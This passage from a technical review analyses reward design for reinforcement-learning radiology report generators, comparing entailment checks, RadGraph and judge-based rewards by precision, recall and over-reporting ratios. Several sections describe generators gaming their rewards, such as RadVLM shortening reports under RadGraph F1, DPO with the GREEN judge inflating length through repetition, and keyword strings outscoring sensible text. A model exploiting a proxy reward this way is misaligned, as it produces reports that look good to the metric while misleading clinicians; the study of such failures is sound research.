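loss = 0.01 × supervised loss + 0.495 × loss for BERTScore + 0.495 × loss for factENT or factENTNLI

The two reinforcement learning losses are lowest when the expected reward is highest. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) explain that the other terms in the loss are needed because a reward for matching words encourages the generator to abandon grammar and write strings of anatomy and disease words. They used the same three weights for their own reward.

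Miura and colleagues tried four values for the supervised weight but always kept the other two weights equal, so their results don't show what a heavier entailment term would do. The loss also has no KL penalty.

### Teaching the check to read radiology

No suitable NLI model existed. A model trained on MedNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from clinical notes, labelled only 53.3% of radiology pairs correctly. Labelling thousands of radiology pairs by hand would have been expensive, so Miura and colleagues wrote six rules to select and label pairs from the MIMIC-CXR training reports automatically.

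| Label | Rule | Example (premise, then hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Similar sentences; the premise has every term in the hypothesis; both affirm or both deny | Heart mildly enlarged; heart mildly to moderately enlarged |
| Neutral | Similar sentences, but the hypothesis adds a term | No edema or consolidation; no edema, consolidation or effusion |
| Neutral | Same terms, opposite positions | Left effusion; right effusion |
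| Neutral | Same kinds of term, but none in common | Partly collapsed lower lobes; enlarged heart |
| Neutral | Same terms, but descriptions from different groups on a fixed list | Normal heart outline; unchanged heart outline |
| Contradiction | All the terms in one sentence occur in the other, and one sentence is a denial | Small effusions on both sides; no effusions |

The rules supplied 6,000 pairs: 2,000 entailments, 2,000 contradictions and 500 from each neutral rule. Adding them to the 13,000 MedNLI pairs raised accuracy on radiology sentences from 53.3% to 77.8%, averaged over five training runs. Accuracy on MedNLI's own test fell from 80.9% to 79.8%.

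The labels are rough. Strictly, a mildly enlarged heart does not entail a mildly to moderately enlarged one, so the first rule trains the model to miss some exaggeration. The third rule trains it to label a finding on the wrong side as neutral, so the shared terms still earn credit.

The accuracy figures come from sentence pairs that a medical expert and a language-processing expert labelled by hand, settling disagreements with a third person. The team released these pairs as *RadNLI* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The team chose similar sentences because most random pairs are neutral.

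### What happened to the counts

Miura and colleagues published precision and recall but no reporting ratio. The labelling program CheXbert marked five findings as present or not in each report: atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and pleural effusion. Because the published precision and recall pool all five findings, dividing recall by precision gives the reporting ratio. With factENT, for example, it is 73.2 / 46.3 = 1.58.

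| Training, tested on MIMIC-CXR | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Reporting ratio | False alarms per 100 findings present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 0.84 | 43 |
| With CIDEr | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 1.03 | 51 |
| With BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 1.46 | 78 |
| With BERTScore and factENT | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 1.58 | 85 |
| With BERTScore and factENTNLI | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 1.29 | 64 |

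For every 100 findings present, the factENT version reports 158, of which 73 are correct and 85 are false alarms. The factENTNLI version reports 129 (recall / precision = 65.1 / 50.3 = 1.29), of which 65 are correct and 64 are false alarms. The check removed about 21 false alarms per 100 findings present, but it also removed about 8 correct findings.

F1 is 56.7% with or without the entailment check, so a developer who looked only at F1 would see no difference between the two versions. This matches the F/2 threshold from the previous section, which predicts that removing findings leaves F1 unchanged when the share of them that are correct is half of F1, or about 28% here. The check removed a net 29 reported findings per 100 present, and 28% of those were correct.

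The supervised version under-reported, with a ratio of 0.84. This may be because Miura and colleagues generated reports by searching for highly probable text, which tends to leave out a finding that is more likely absent than present. Random sampling would roughly match how often findings appear in the references.

Most of the over-reporting came from BERTScore, which raised the ratio from 0.84 to 1.46 before either factual reward was added. Adding factENT raised it by only another 0.12. Reinforcement learning alone did not cause the over-reporting, because the version trained with CIDEr had a ratio of 1.03. BERTScore was meant to capture synonyms and distant negations, but it can give a sentence and its denial a high similarity score. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns that BERTScore may reward statements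 that are plausible but wrong.

The published comparisons don't fully separate the effects of the rewards. BERTScore had a weight of 0.99 when it was the only reward and 0.495 when a factual reward was added, so some of the resulting change could come from halving BERTScore's weight. No version used factENT or factENTNLI without BERTScore. The two factual rewards can be compared more directly with each other, because the weights are the same and only the rule for giving credit differs.

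A second set of scores from the same paper suggests that the entailment check worked as intended. The team scored every version's reports with both factual rewards. Reports from the version trained with BERTScore alone scored 35.9% on factENT and 33.0% on factENTNLI, a gap of 2.9 points. Training on factENT widened the gap to 4.7 points (39.5% against 34.8%), so more of the credit came from terms in contradictory sentences. Training on factENTNLI narrowed it to 0.6 points (38.5% against 37.9%). The gap is only a net figure, since entailment can also add credit, and the NLI model used for scoring also supplied the factENTNLI training reward.

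The team repeated the test on all 3,335 reports in Open-i, a collection from hospitals in Indiana. Disease is rarer in this collection, and the team used none of its reports for training.

| Training, tested on Open-i | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 44.7 | 32.7 | 37.8 | 0.73 |
| With CIDEr | 48.2 | 24.2 | 32.2 | 0.50 |
| With BERTScore | 47.7 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 0.98 |
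| With BERTScore and factENT | 44.0 | 53.5 | 48.3 | 1.22 |
| With BERTScore and factENTNLI | 48.7 | 46.9 | 47.8 | 0.96 |

Here the check removed the over-reporting, lowering the ratio of findings reported to findings present from 1.22 to 0.96. Per 100 findings present, false alarms fell from 68 to 49 and correct findings fell from 53 to 47. Rewarding BERTScore alone did not cause over-reporting on these reports, although it again raised the ratio above the supervised version's. The same generator can therefore over-report at one hospital and report about the right number of findings at another.

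### Which findings changed

The pooled ratio hides large differences between the five findings. Miura and colleagues also published precision and recall for each one on MIMIC-CXR, which give these reporting ratios:

| Finding | Present in references | BERTScore alone | With factENT | With factENTNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 604 | 1.69 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| Cardiomegaly | 535 | 2.05 | 2.37 | 1.63 |
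| Consolidation | 157 | 1.76 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Edema | 645 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Pleural effusion | 772 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

With the check, the generator reported about 780 fewer findings, and cardiomegaly accounted for half of that drop. The generator went from over-reporting edema to under-reporting it, and its over-reporting of pleural effusion, the finding in the team's example, rose slightly. The 29% excess therefore combines findings that the generator still reports far too often with others that it reports too seldom.

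The check had odd effects on some of the other conditions that CheXbert labels. With factENT, the generator found 17.0% of pneumonias at a precision of 62.1%. With factENTNLI, it never reported pneumonia correctly on either dataset, and its accuracy was the same as that of a generator that never mentions pneumonia.

Over-reporting of enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the outline of the heart and the structures around it, increased, however. The published precision and recall imply that the factENT version reported it in about 460 of the 2,347 test reports and the factENTNLI version in about 1,150, compared with 111 of the reference reports. This increase cancels the improvement on the other labels. Across all 12 disease labels, the two versions reported about 5,080 and 5,100 findings, compared with 4,316 in the references.

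That label may be unreliable. Miura and colleagues caution that CheXbert is weaker and less stable on many of the conditions outside the main five. Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, ran the released factENTNLI model on 1,624 MIMIC-CXR cases and found that it never correctly detected an enlarged cardiomediastinum. A model that names the condition in half of its reports would probably be right at least some of the time, so the high count may come from how the labels were assigned. Without this label, the ratio over the other 11 diseases falls from 1.10 to 0.94, and the check again reduces over-reporting.

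### A reward that led to under-reporting

Two years before the check, Liu and colleagues had already warned that a generator could exploit scores based on word overlap, which give credit to "mild pleural effusion" even when the reference reads "no pleural effusion". Their remedy was the Clinically Coherent Reward, which compares disease labels instead of words. For each disease it adds

P(present in generated) × P(present in reference) + P(absent in generated) × P(absent in reference)

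A labelling program sets the probability that a disease is present to 1 if the report affirms it, 0 if the report denies it or doesn't mention it, and 0.5 if the report is uncertain. When neither report is uncertain, the reward is 1 if they agree and 0 if they disagree. An uncertain statement in the generated report earns 0.5 whatever the reference report contains.

This reward gives equal credit for agreeing that a disease is absent and agreeing that it is present. If the reference affirms a disease with probability p, and otherwise denies it or doesn't mention it, then affirming the disease scores p on average and leaving it out scores 1 − p. Affirming therefore scores higher only when p is above 50%. Under F1, the threshold for the generators above would be about 28%. Hedging never scores higher on average than the better of the two definite answers, because one of them always averages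 at least 0.5.

Most diseases are absent from most X-rays, so the safe answer is usually to leave them out. In the version of MIMIC-CXR that Liu and colleagues used, a report that never affirmed any label would have been right 82.8% of the time. Their results show the expected shift:

| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Reporting ratio | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 41.9 | 36.0 | 0.86 | 83.4 |
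| Clinically Coherent Reward | 63.4 | 22.7 | 0.36 | 86.8 |
| Both | 58.6 | 23.7 | 0.40 | 86.7 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor recall directly to their reward, which optimises accuracy. They add that the right balance between precision and recall depends on the use. Screening needs high recall. Doctors in intensive care often order an X-ray to confirm a strong suspicion, so precision matters more there. For other uses, they suggest maximising recall at a fixed precision, or maximising an F-score with a chosen weight on recall.

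When Miura and colleagues rebuilt this system and scored it on their five findings, precision was 66.4% and recall 18.7%, which gives a reporting ratio of 18.7 / 66.4 = 0.28. For every 100 findings present, the system finds 19 and raises 9 or 10 false alarms. That is by far the fewest false alarms of the systems compared here, but it misses four out of five findings. Its generator was also older and weaker, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

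### What happened when others reused the models and the score

The re-run by Nicolson and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication. They downloaded the trained models, tested them on their own selection of cases, and averaged the results over 14 labels with equal weight.

| Released model | Dataset | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factENT | MIMIC-CXR | 38.1 | 24.4 | 23.5 |
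| factENTNLI | MIMIC-CXR | 41.2 | 32.9 | 31.1 |
| factENT | Open-i | 27.5 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| factENTNLI | Open-i | 35.4 | 25.6 | 23.4 |

With the check, precision was higher on both datasets, while recall was slightly lower on Open-i and higher on MIMIC-CXR. These figures are macro-averages, so they can't be converted into reporting ratios. They also differ from the original results. Averaging Miura and colleagues' figures for the 14 labels in the same way gives precision and recall of about 36% for both models on MIMIC-CXR. The selection of cases or the treatment of labels could explain the discrepancy, but for now the size of the loss of recall is uncertain.

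Nicolson and colleagues also used factENTNLI as one of several rewards for a generator of their own. The generator got its highest F1 on disease labels with a different reward, the similarity between whole reports as measured by CXR-BERT, a language model trained on radiology text. That reward also penalizes some errors too lightly. It gave a sample sentence 0.86 out of 1 when "pneumonia" was replaced with "tuberculosis", higher than the 0.78 it gave when the location was left out.

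Delbrouck and colleagues pursued the same goal as the entailment check more directly. Their reward uses RadGraph, a set of radiology reports in which radiologists marked each observation as present, absent or uncertain. A model trained on these reports labels the observations in the generated report and the reference, and an observation counts only if both its name and its status match. Because "effusion, present" does not match "effusion, absent", the reward needs neither an NLI model nor a search for the most similar sentence.

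They used factENTNLI as a test score, with the original NLI model. Their best generator reached 43.3% on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 37.9% for the generator that Miura and colleagues had trained on that score. The generators differed, but their scores had been fairly close after supervised training alone, at 26.8% and 24.4%. A reward that directly records whether findings are present or absent seems to prevent contradictions at least as well as an entailment check.

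For observations marked as present, the RadGraph-trained generator had a precision of 33.6% and a recall of 29.8%. Its ratio of recall to precision was 0.89, compared with 0.59 after supervised training alone. These figures count matching words rather than diseases, so they are not directly comparable with the ratios above, but by this measure the reward brought the generator closer to balance without making it over-report.

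### What the check could not establish or catch

No radiologist compared reports written with and without the check, so the human evaluation can't show whether it helped. Miura and colleagues asked two radiologists which of two generated reports was closer to the reference in 100 cases. One report came from the team's BERTScore version and the other from R2Gen, an older system trained only by imitation. The radiologists preferred the BERTScore version in 36.5% of judgements and R2Gen in 12.0%, and saw no difference in 51.5%. The team chose the BERTScore version, its simplest, because expert judgements are expensive, and argued that the result weakly supports the others. The BERTScore version over-reported by 46%.

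In the study by Delbrouck and colleagues, two radiologists compared the entailment version with the RadGraph-trained generator on up to 100 X-rays. On average, both preferred the RadGraph-trained one.

All the reporting ratios also depend on how accurately a program reads the reports. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a review, describes a study in which F1 on disease labels did not agree well with radiologists' judgements of accuracy, while BERTScore was more reliable. But over-reporting rose when BERTScore was the training reward, which suggests that a score can be useful for ranking reports and still be a poor reward.

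The rule misses some errors because it withdraws credit only for contradictions. In one published example, the reference report describes no significant change in heart size, while the entailment-trained generator's report describes a mildly enlarged heart. Both can be true, so the correct verdict is neutral. "Heart" keeps its credit because both reports contain it, and "enlarged" is penalized no more than any other unmatched term.

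The check can also reward a generator for reporting a possible finding as definite. In another example, the reference reads "Superimposed mild edema cannot be excluded", and the generator trained with the check wrote that there was mild edema. A doctor could respond very differently to these two statements. The six rules have no category for a possible finding, so "edema" earns full credit if the NLI model calls the pair neutral or an entailment. The RadGraph reward has a label for uncertainty, but the generator trained on it recovered none of the words marked as uncertain and turned about 30% of them into definite statements that the finding was present or absent.

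The entailment check compares the generated report with the radiologist's reference report, not with the X-ray. If the radiologist overlooked a small effusion and wrote that there was none, a generator that reports it correctly loses credit. If the radiologist didn't mention effusions, the correct statement counts as a false alarm. The check also can't screen reports for new patients, because no reference exists until a radiologist has written one.

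## Do newer report generators still over-report, and is that a fault?

Some newer generators over-report far more than the early ones did. The generator in *OraPO* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) names 2.4 findings for every one in the references, even though its reward includes an entailment check. Others name too few findings, and some have learned to write reports that are too short or repetitive. These differences depend largely on what the reward counts. Whether over-reporting is a fault depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm.

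### Rewards for matching facts

In 2022, Delbrouck and colleagues compared three versions of their RadGraph reward. The simplest uses only each word and its status (present, absent or uncertain). The second also checks whether the word is linked to another, as "effusion" is to its location. The strictest also requires the link's type and the word at the other end to match.

All three versions of the reward improved on supervised training, but the strictest helped least. F1 on the five common findings rose from 44.8% to 59.4% with the simplest version, 62.2% with the second and 51.4% with the strictest. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that the strictest version is too hard to satisfy. Only 20.4% of the links written by the generator trained with it were correct, so the rest lowered the reward even when they were partly right.

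Gundersen and colleagues later used the strictest version as the only reward for RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter generator. They trained other copies of the model on RadCliQ (the weighted sum of several scores), BERTScore, and GLEU (related to BLEU).

| Reward | Average length (characters) | RadGraph F1 (%) | CheXbert F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 |
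| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 |

Training with RadGraph F1 as the reward cut the reports to less than half their length and lowered agreement on disease labels (CheXbert F1) by 15 points. RadGraph F1 itself rose by only 1.1 points, less than it did with any of the other rewards. The table uses a more lenient version of RadGraph F1 than the reward did, so the reward may have risen more. Gundersen and colleagues see strong signs of reward hacking here.

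Under the F1 formula, a short report can outscore a longer one that gets more items right. Suppose the reference contains ten scored items. A report with two stock items, both correct, scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 10) = 0.33. If the generator adds eight riskier items and only one of them matches, the score falls to 2 × 3 / (10 + 10) = 0.30. The reward then favours leaving out items the generator tends to get wrong, which are likely to include many diseases.

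The reports from Delbrouck and colleagues' generators did not shrink in this way. Their median length was 25% below that of the references after supervised training and 7% below it after training with the second version of the reward. That reward also included BERTScore, whose recall tends to fall when a report leaves things out. This may have kept the reports from shrinking, although the generators also differed from RadVLM in size and training method.

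RadCliQ, a composite reward, offers similar protection because a report that gains on one component by dropping text can lose on the others. Training with it produced the highest CheXbert F1, but training with BERTScore or GLEU came within a point and kept the reports at their original length, so a composite reward was not needed to avoid the collapse. Gundersen and colleagues published no precision or recall for the disease labels, so it is unclear whether any of these versions over-reported.

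A reward for matching facts can also favour nonsense. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a reference report that describes clear lungs, a normal heart and no effusion or pneumonia. A sensible paraphrase scores 0.50 on RadGraph F1, while a string of keywords that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.75.

The example shows what kind of text can score well, but it didn't come from a trained generator. When Guo and colleagues trained a generator with RadGraph F1 as the reward, its wording overlapped slightly more with that of the references, which would be unlikely if it had learned to write strings of keywords. They got better results by rewarding BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words.

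| Reward | BLEU-4 | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Reporting ratio | False alarms per 100 findings present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.118 | 52.6 | 43.1 | 0.82 | 39 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 52.9 | 44.0 | 0.83 | 39 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 56.9 | 45.5 | 0.80 | 34 |

None of these versions over-reports. Training on BLEU-4 raised both precision and recall, but the generator still missed more than half of the findings.

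A reward for wording also improves diagnosis. Radiologists reuse many stock phrases, so matching their wording often means matching their diagnosis. Guo and colleagues tested this link by sampling four reports for each X-ray and scoring them with both BLEU-4 and F1 on disease labels. The two scores would have shifted a report's probability in the same direction 75.6% of the time before reinforcement learning and 80.5% of the time afterwards.

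In this set-up, rewarding disease labels directly made training collapse early every time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to large swings in the score between reports for the same X-ray. Their training also depended on the KL penalty, without which the average reward fell towards zero. Even with the penalty, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps unless they periodically reset the policy to its best checkpoint so far and measured the penalty from there. They also varied the penalty from report to report, lowering it for above-average reports in which the starting model had low confidence and raising it for below-average reports.

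### A judge that favoured longer reports

Rewards from a model judge can inflate report length. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the generator CheXagent write four reports for each X-ray. GREEN, a model judge that lists errors and matched findings, scored each one against the reference report. The highest- and lowest-scoring reports formed a training pair.

The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred report in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike the reinforcement learning described so far, DPO samples no new reports during training. The judge's score still serves as a proxy reward, because it determines which report in each pair is the preferred one.

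The preferred reports were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones. Yet in the DPO version that scored highest on GREEN, the average length rose from 55.8 to 140.2 words, while the references averaged 58.4. Most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, word for word or paraphrased, possibly because the judge counts a repeated correct statement as another match.

Hein and colleagues corrected the score for length:

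length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(length of report ÷ length of reference, 1)

A report with a GREEN score of 0.36 that is twice as long as its reference gets 0.18. A report shorter than its reference gets no bonus, because the divisor never falls below 1. The team used this score to choose among trained versions, without changing the training pairs. The selected DPO version averaged 68.7 words.

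DPO improved CheXagent more with BERTScore as the judge than with GREEN. The average of four versions of F1 on disease labels rose from 47.9% to 53.7% with BERTScore and to 51.4% with GREEN. Hein and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation may have limited the gain with GREEN.

However, longer reports are not always inflated. Reports from a newer generator, CheXagent-2, initially averaged 46.8 words, well below the references. Training with GREEN raised the average to 60.9, close to the references, and this time GREEN did better on disease labels (56.4% against 55.0%). Neither comparison shows whether the generators over-reported disease, since F1 can stay the same while the reporting ratio changes.

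### An entailment reward and too much disease

The reward in OraPO does count disease, and an entailment check does the counting. GPT-4.1 first splits the generated report into short facts, such as "no pleural effusion". A language model then checks whether any of these facts entails each of 14 labels. A label counts as reported if at least one fact entails it. The program compares the result with the labels of the reference report, computes precision P and recall R for that one report, and combines them:

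reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R + ξ)

This is Fβ, an F-score with an adjustable weight. It equals the ordinary F1 when β is 1, and raising β gives recall more weight relative to precision. The tiny constant ξ only prevents division by zero.

Chen, Yu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 X-ray studies. Its results on MIMIC-CXR are below, next to those of two systems that learned by imitation from far more data. All figures pool the 14 labels.

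| Generator | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Reporting ratio | False alarms per 100 findings present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OraPO | 34.2 | 81.1 | 48.1 | 2.37 | 156 |
| EKAGen | 51.7 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 0.93 | 45 |
| MambaXray-L | 56.1 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 0.82 | 36 |

Reaching a similar F1 with so little data is an achievement. But about two out of three findings that OraPO reports are absent from the reference. (Two of the 14 labels, "no finding" and "support devices", are not diseases, so a few of these errors are not false diagnoses.)

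The entailment check could not prevent this because OraPO uses it only to turn text into labels. The F-score, not the check, determines the penalty for a false finding. In the earlier factENTNLI reward, by contrast, a contradiction removed credit for a shared term.

The price follows from the same reasoning as the F/2 rule for F1. Leaving out ξ and writing the score in counts gives

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / (β² × present + reported)

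where TP is again the number of matches. One more finding with probability p adds p to TP on average and 1 to "reported". The score rises when

p > TP / (β² × present + reported) = Fβ / (1 + β²)

With OraPO's pooled precision and recall, the thresholds are as follows.

| β | Fβ | Reporting a finding pays if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 13% |

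As with F1, the rule is only approximate when the reward comes from one report at a time. To see the effect of β on a single report's score, suppose the reference contains two findings. One generated report lists one of them and nothing else, and another lists both but adds two false ones. With β at 1, both reports score 0.67. With β at 2, the first scores 0.56 and the second scores 0.83.

Chen, Yu and colleagues do not state which β they used. In the *Supplementary Material of OraPO*, they describe the generator as deliberately recall-oriented, which suggests a value above 1. But even the neutral value of 1 would reward the generator for reporting findings that have a 25% chance of being present.

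Two other features of the training probably added to the over-reporting. The first is that the team balanced the 14 labels in its 1,000 studies, which makes rare diseases look common. Suppose a faint shadow is five times as frequent in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. If 3% of patients have pneumonia, close to the 2.7% in the team's validation data, a patient with the shadow has a 13% chance of having pneumonia. In a training set where 30% have pneumonia, the chance would be 68%. A generator trained on that set will report pneumonia too readily in a population where only 3% have it.

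The second is a correction for failed samples. In about 30% of groups over the first 50 training steps, all eight reports for an X-ray scored zero. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, because no report is better than the average. Chen, Yu and colleagues therefore added a DPO step that trains the policy to prefer the reference report to its own failed ones. A report scores zero when it contains no correct finding, so this step pushes the policy away from such reports.

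They tested the parts separately on CheXpert Plus, a collection of X-rays and reports. The figures are averages that weight the 14 labels equally, so they don't give a reporting ratio.

| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| GRPO with the entailment-based reward | 20.4 | 60.5 | 29.1 |
| The same with the DPO step | 23.7 | 83.2 | 34.1 |

Recall was already three times precision before the DPO step, so that step cannot be the main cause of the imbalance. DPO then raised recall a lot and precision slightly.

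The published examples also show that the check is lenient. In one, it accepts "Left perihilar opacity with patchy distribution" (a patchy shadow near the centre of the left lung) as support for three labels: lung opacity, consolidation and pneumonia. Such a shadow can have other causes, so a strict NLI model would classify the inference to pneumonia as neutral. A vague sentence can therefore be rewarded for several diseases at once during training.

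In another example, the reference describes one small calcified granuloma, a kind of scar, in the upper left lung. The generated report describes nodules in both lungs but still gets full credit for "lung lesion". It also reports pleural effusions, which the reference rules out, and this error does count against it. Chen, Yu and colleagues plan to add location, side and severity to the reward.

### How many false alarms is a missed finding worth?

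Chen, Yu and colleagues defend the low precision as a deliberate trade-off. They argue that a missed abnormality can delay or prevent treatment, while a false alarm generally leads only to another review. Radiologists check the draft anyway, and the team cites earlier work suggesting that radiologists prefer an assistant that misses few abnormalities.

This defence has a simple numerical form. Suppose a missed finding costs k times as much as a false alarm. If a finding has probability p, leaving it out costs p × k on average, and reporting it costs 1 − p. Reporting is the cheaper choice when p is above 1 / (1 + k). A generator that reports everything above a threshold t therefore behaves as if

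k = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 50% treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At 28.5%, roughly half the F1 of Miura and colleagues' best generators, a miss counts as much as 2.5 false alarms. OraPO's threshold would be 24% if β was 1, and a miss would then count as much as 3.2 false alarms. If β was 2, a miss would count as much as about 7 false alarms.

A reporting ratio above 1 is not a fault in itself. If a miss is 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, a good generator should report some findings that are probably absent. Developers who train on F1 or Fβ give a relative weight to misses and false alarms, whether they intend to or not. That weight isn't based on patient outcomes, and with F1 it depends on how accurate the generator is.

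We can test the defence without guessing β by comparing OraPO with MambaXray-L. For every 100 findings present, OraPO finds 35 more than MambaXray-L and raises 120 more false alarms, or about 3.4 extra false alarms for each extra finding. OraPO is therefore the better choice only if missing a finding is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

High recall alone is weak evidence of skill, because a generator that marked every label positive would have a recall of 100%. In the version of MIMIC-CXR that Liu and colleagues used, 17.2% of the labels were positive, so such a generator would have a precision of 17.2% and an F1 of 29%. OraPO does much better than that, but its advantage over other systems is less certain. On 200 X-ray studies labelled by three radiologists, its F1, averaged over labels, was 28.8%, compared with 28.0% for MambaXray-L and 30.1% for GPT-5, a general model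 with no special training for the task.

Chen, Yu and colleagues did not measure the consequences of missed findings or false alarms, and they report no trial in which radiologists worked with the drafts. They do mention a study in which drafts from language models cut reporting time by 24%. False findings would reduce that saving, because a radiologist has to look for each one before deleting it.

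The MIMIC-CXR references that Miura and colleagues used contain about 1.8 diseases each. As a rough estimate, a radiologist would see nearly three false findings per report at OraPO's rate of 156 false alarms per 100 findings present, and about two false findings for every three reports at MambaXray-L's rate. Readers who learn that most reported findings are wrong may also stop taking the correct ones seriously, which would undo part of the gain in recall.

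The harm from a false alarm depends on who reads the draft next. A radiologist who deletes a false effusion loses a little time, but if nobody deletes it, the patient could have further scans or treatment for a disease that isn't there. The harm from a miss also varies. Overlooking a collapsed lung is usually far more dangerous than overlooking an old rib fracture, yet Fβ applies the same β to both.

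A more serious problem with this defence is that a report can express doubt. A 24% chance of pneumonia may well justify telling a doctor that pneumonia is possible, but it doesn't justify writing that the patient has it, which would be wrong about three times out of four. OraPO's reward can't encourage this distinction, because it treats each label as either reported or not.

### Letting the user set the balance

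Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, avoid fixing one cost ratio for everyone. Their generator takes a number λ between 0 and 1 along with the X-ray, and the clinical part of its reward is

clinical reward = λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall

This part of the reward doesn't penalize false alarms at λ = 0 or misses at λ = 1. During training, the program draws a new λ at random for each example and uses it both in the reward and inside the network that writes the report. The generator thus learns to report at every setting, so a hospital can later choose a low λ for screening or a high λ for confirming a suspected disease without retraining the model.

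The control worked as intended on MIMIC-CXR. As Chen, Jin and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, precision rose and recall fell. F1 was highest at λ = 0.3, a setting that gives recall 70% of the weight:

| Measure | Result at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Precision | 50.5% |
| Recall | 65.6% |
| F1 | 57.1% |
| Reporting ratio | 1.30 |
| False alarms per 100 findings present | 64 |

The generator with the best F1 still over-reports by 30%. F1 is highest when a generator reports every finding whose probability is above half that F1, here 28.5%. A developer who picks λ for the best F1 therefore again values a miss at about 2.5 false alarms, but this time a user who disagrees can change λ.

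For every 100 findings present, OraPO detects about 15 more than this setting does and raises about 92 more false alarms, or roughly six for each extra finding. That trade-off is harder to defend than the one against MambaXray-L. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Chen, Jin and colleagues count an uncertain finding in a report as positive, while other teams, including Guo and colleagues, count it as negative. Counting uncertain findings as positive also means that "possible pneumonia" in the reference matches "pneumonia" in the generated report, so the generator has no incentive to learn how to hedge.

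The same reward can lead to over-reporting with one training method and under-reporting with another. Chen, Jin and colleagues trained one version with the clinical reward and GRPO, which compares each report with others generated for the same X-ray. Its ratio of recall to precision was 1.30. They also trained a version with the same reward but without that comparison. It had a precision of 59.0% and a recall of 33.0%, which gives a ratio of 0.56.

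Clinical scores made up 90% of the reward in this work, and wording measures made up the rest. Before scoring the reports, the team removed repeated sentences and sentences shorter than three words, so the results don't show how much repetition or broken text the training produced. The researchers have not yet tested the generator with human readers.

### Bringing the X-ray into the reward

All the rewards above compare one text with another text or with labels taken from it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation with Evidence-aware Rewards* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the image in its reward. Given an X-ray and a report, a separate model produces a heat map for each disease, marking the parts of the image that relate to it. It makes one set of maps from the generated report and another from the reference.

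The reward then handles each kind of result separately. For a correct finding, it encourages the two heat maps to overlap. For a missed finding, it encourages the map from the generated report to come closer to the one from the reference. For a false alarm, it applies a penalty that grows with the strength of the heat map. The false-alarm term has the same nominal weight as the term for misses.

The resulting system has a precision of 63.2% and a recall of 62.5%. The model it started from was already about as balanced, at 62.8% and 61.3%, so the new reward can explain little of the balance. GPT-5 also merges four drafts into the final report, which makes the effect of the reward harder to isolate. The published F1 of 60.8% is lower than the 62.8% that pooled counts would give, so the figures must be averages over reports or diseases, and they don't yield an exact reporting ratio.

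The program still identifies false alarms by comparing disease labels in the two texts, so even with the image, this reward penalises a correct finding that the radiologist missed.

Checking a report against itself would be an even weaker test. Many X-ray reports end with an impression, a short summary of the main findings, and a reward could check whether the impression agrees with the findings section. But a generator that invents an effusion in the findings and repeats it in the impression would pass.

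## What has an added entailment or similarity term done for captions, summaries, dialogue and translation?

In most of these tasks, adding an entailment term made the generated text agree better with its reference or source, with little loss in other automatic scores. People confirmed the improvement for video captions and for chatbots with a set persona. The main study of summaries did not measure whether the term made them more correct, and the entailment models of the time proved unreliable for evaluating summaries. When similarity of meaning replaced word overlap as the reward in translation, people rated the results higher for three languages and lower for a fourth.

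### A penalty for captions that do not follow

CIDEr counts shared word sequences, so one badly wrong word may lower the score only slightly. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2017) gives examples from the training of a video captioner. In one, the human caption was "a man and a woman is swimming in the pool", and the captioner wrote "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool". The captioner's sentence scored 1.93 on CIDEr, more than twice the average for a supervised model, but an entailment model assigned only a 2% probability to it following from the human caption.

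Their remedy, CIDEnt, subtracts a fixed penalty λ from captions that fail an entailment check:

CIDEnt = CIDEr − λ if Ent is below 0.33

CIDEnt = CIDEr otherwise

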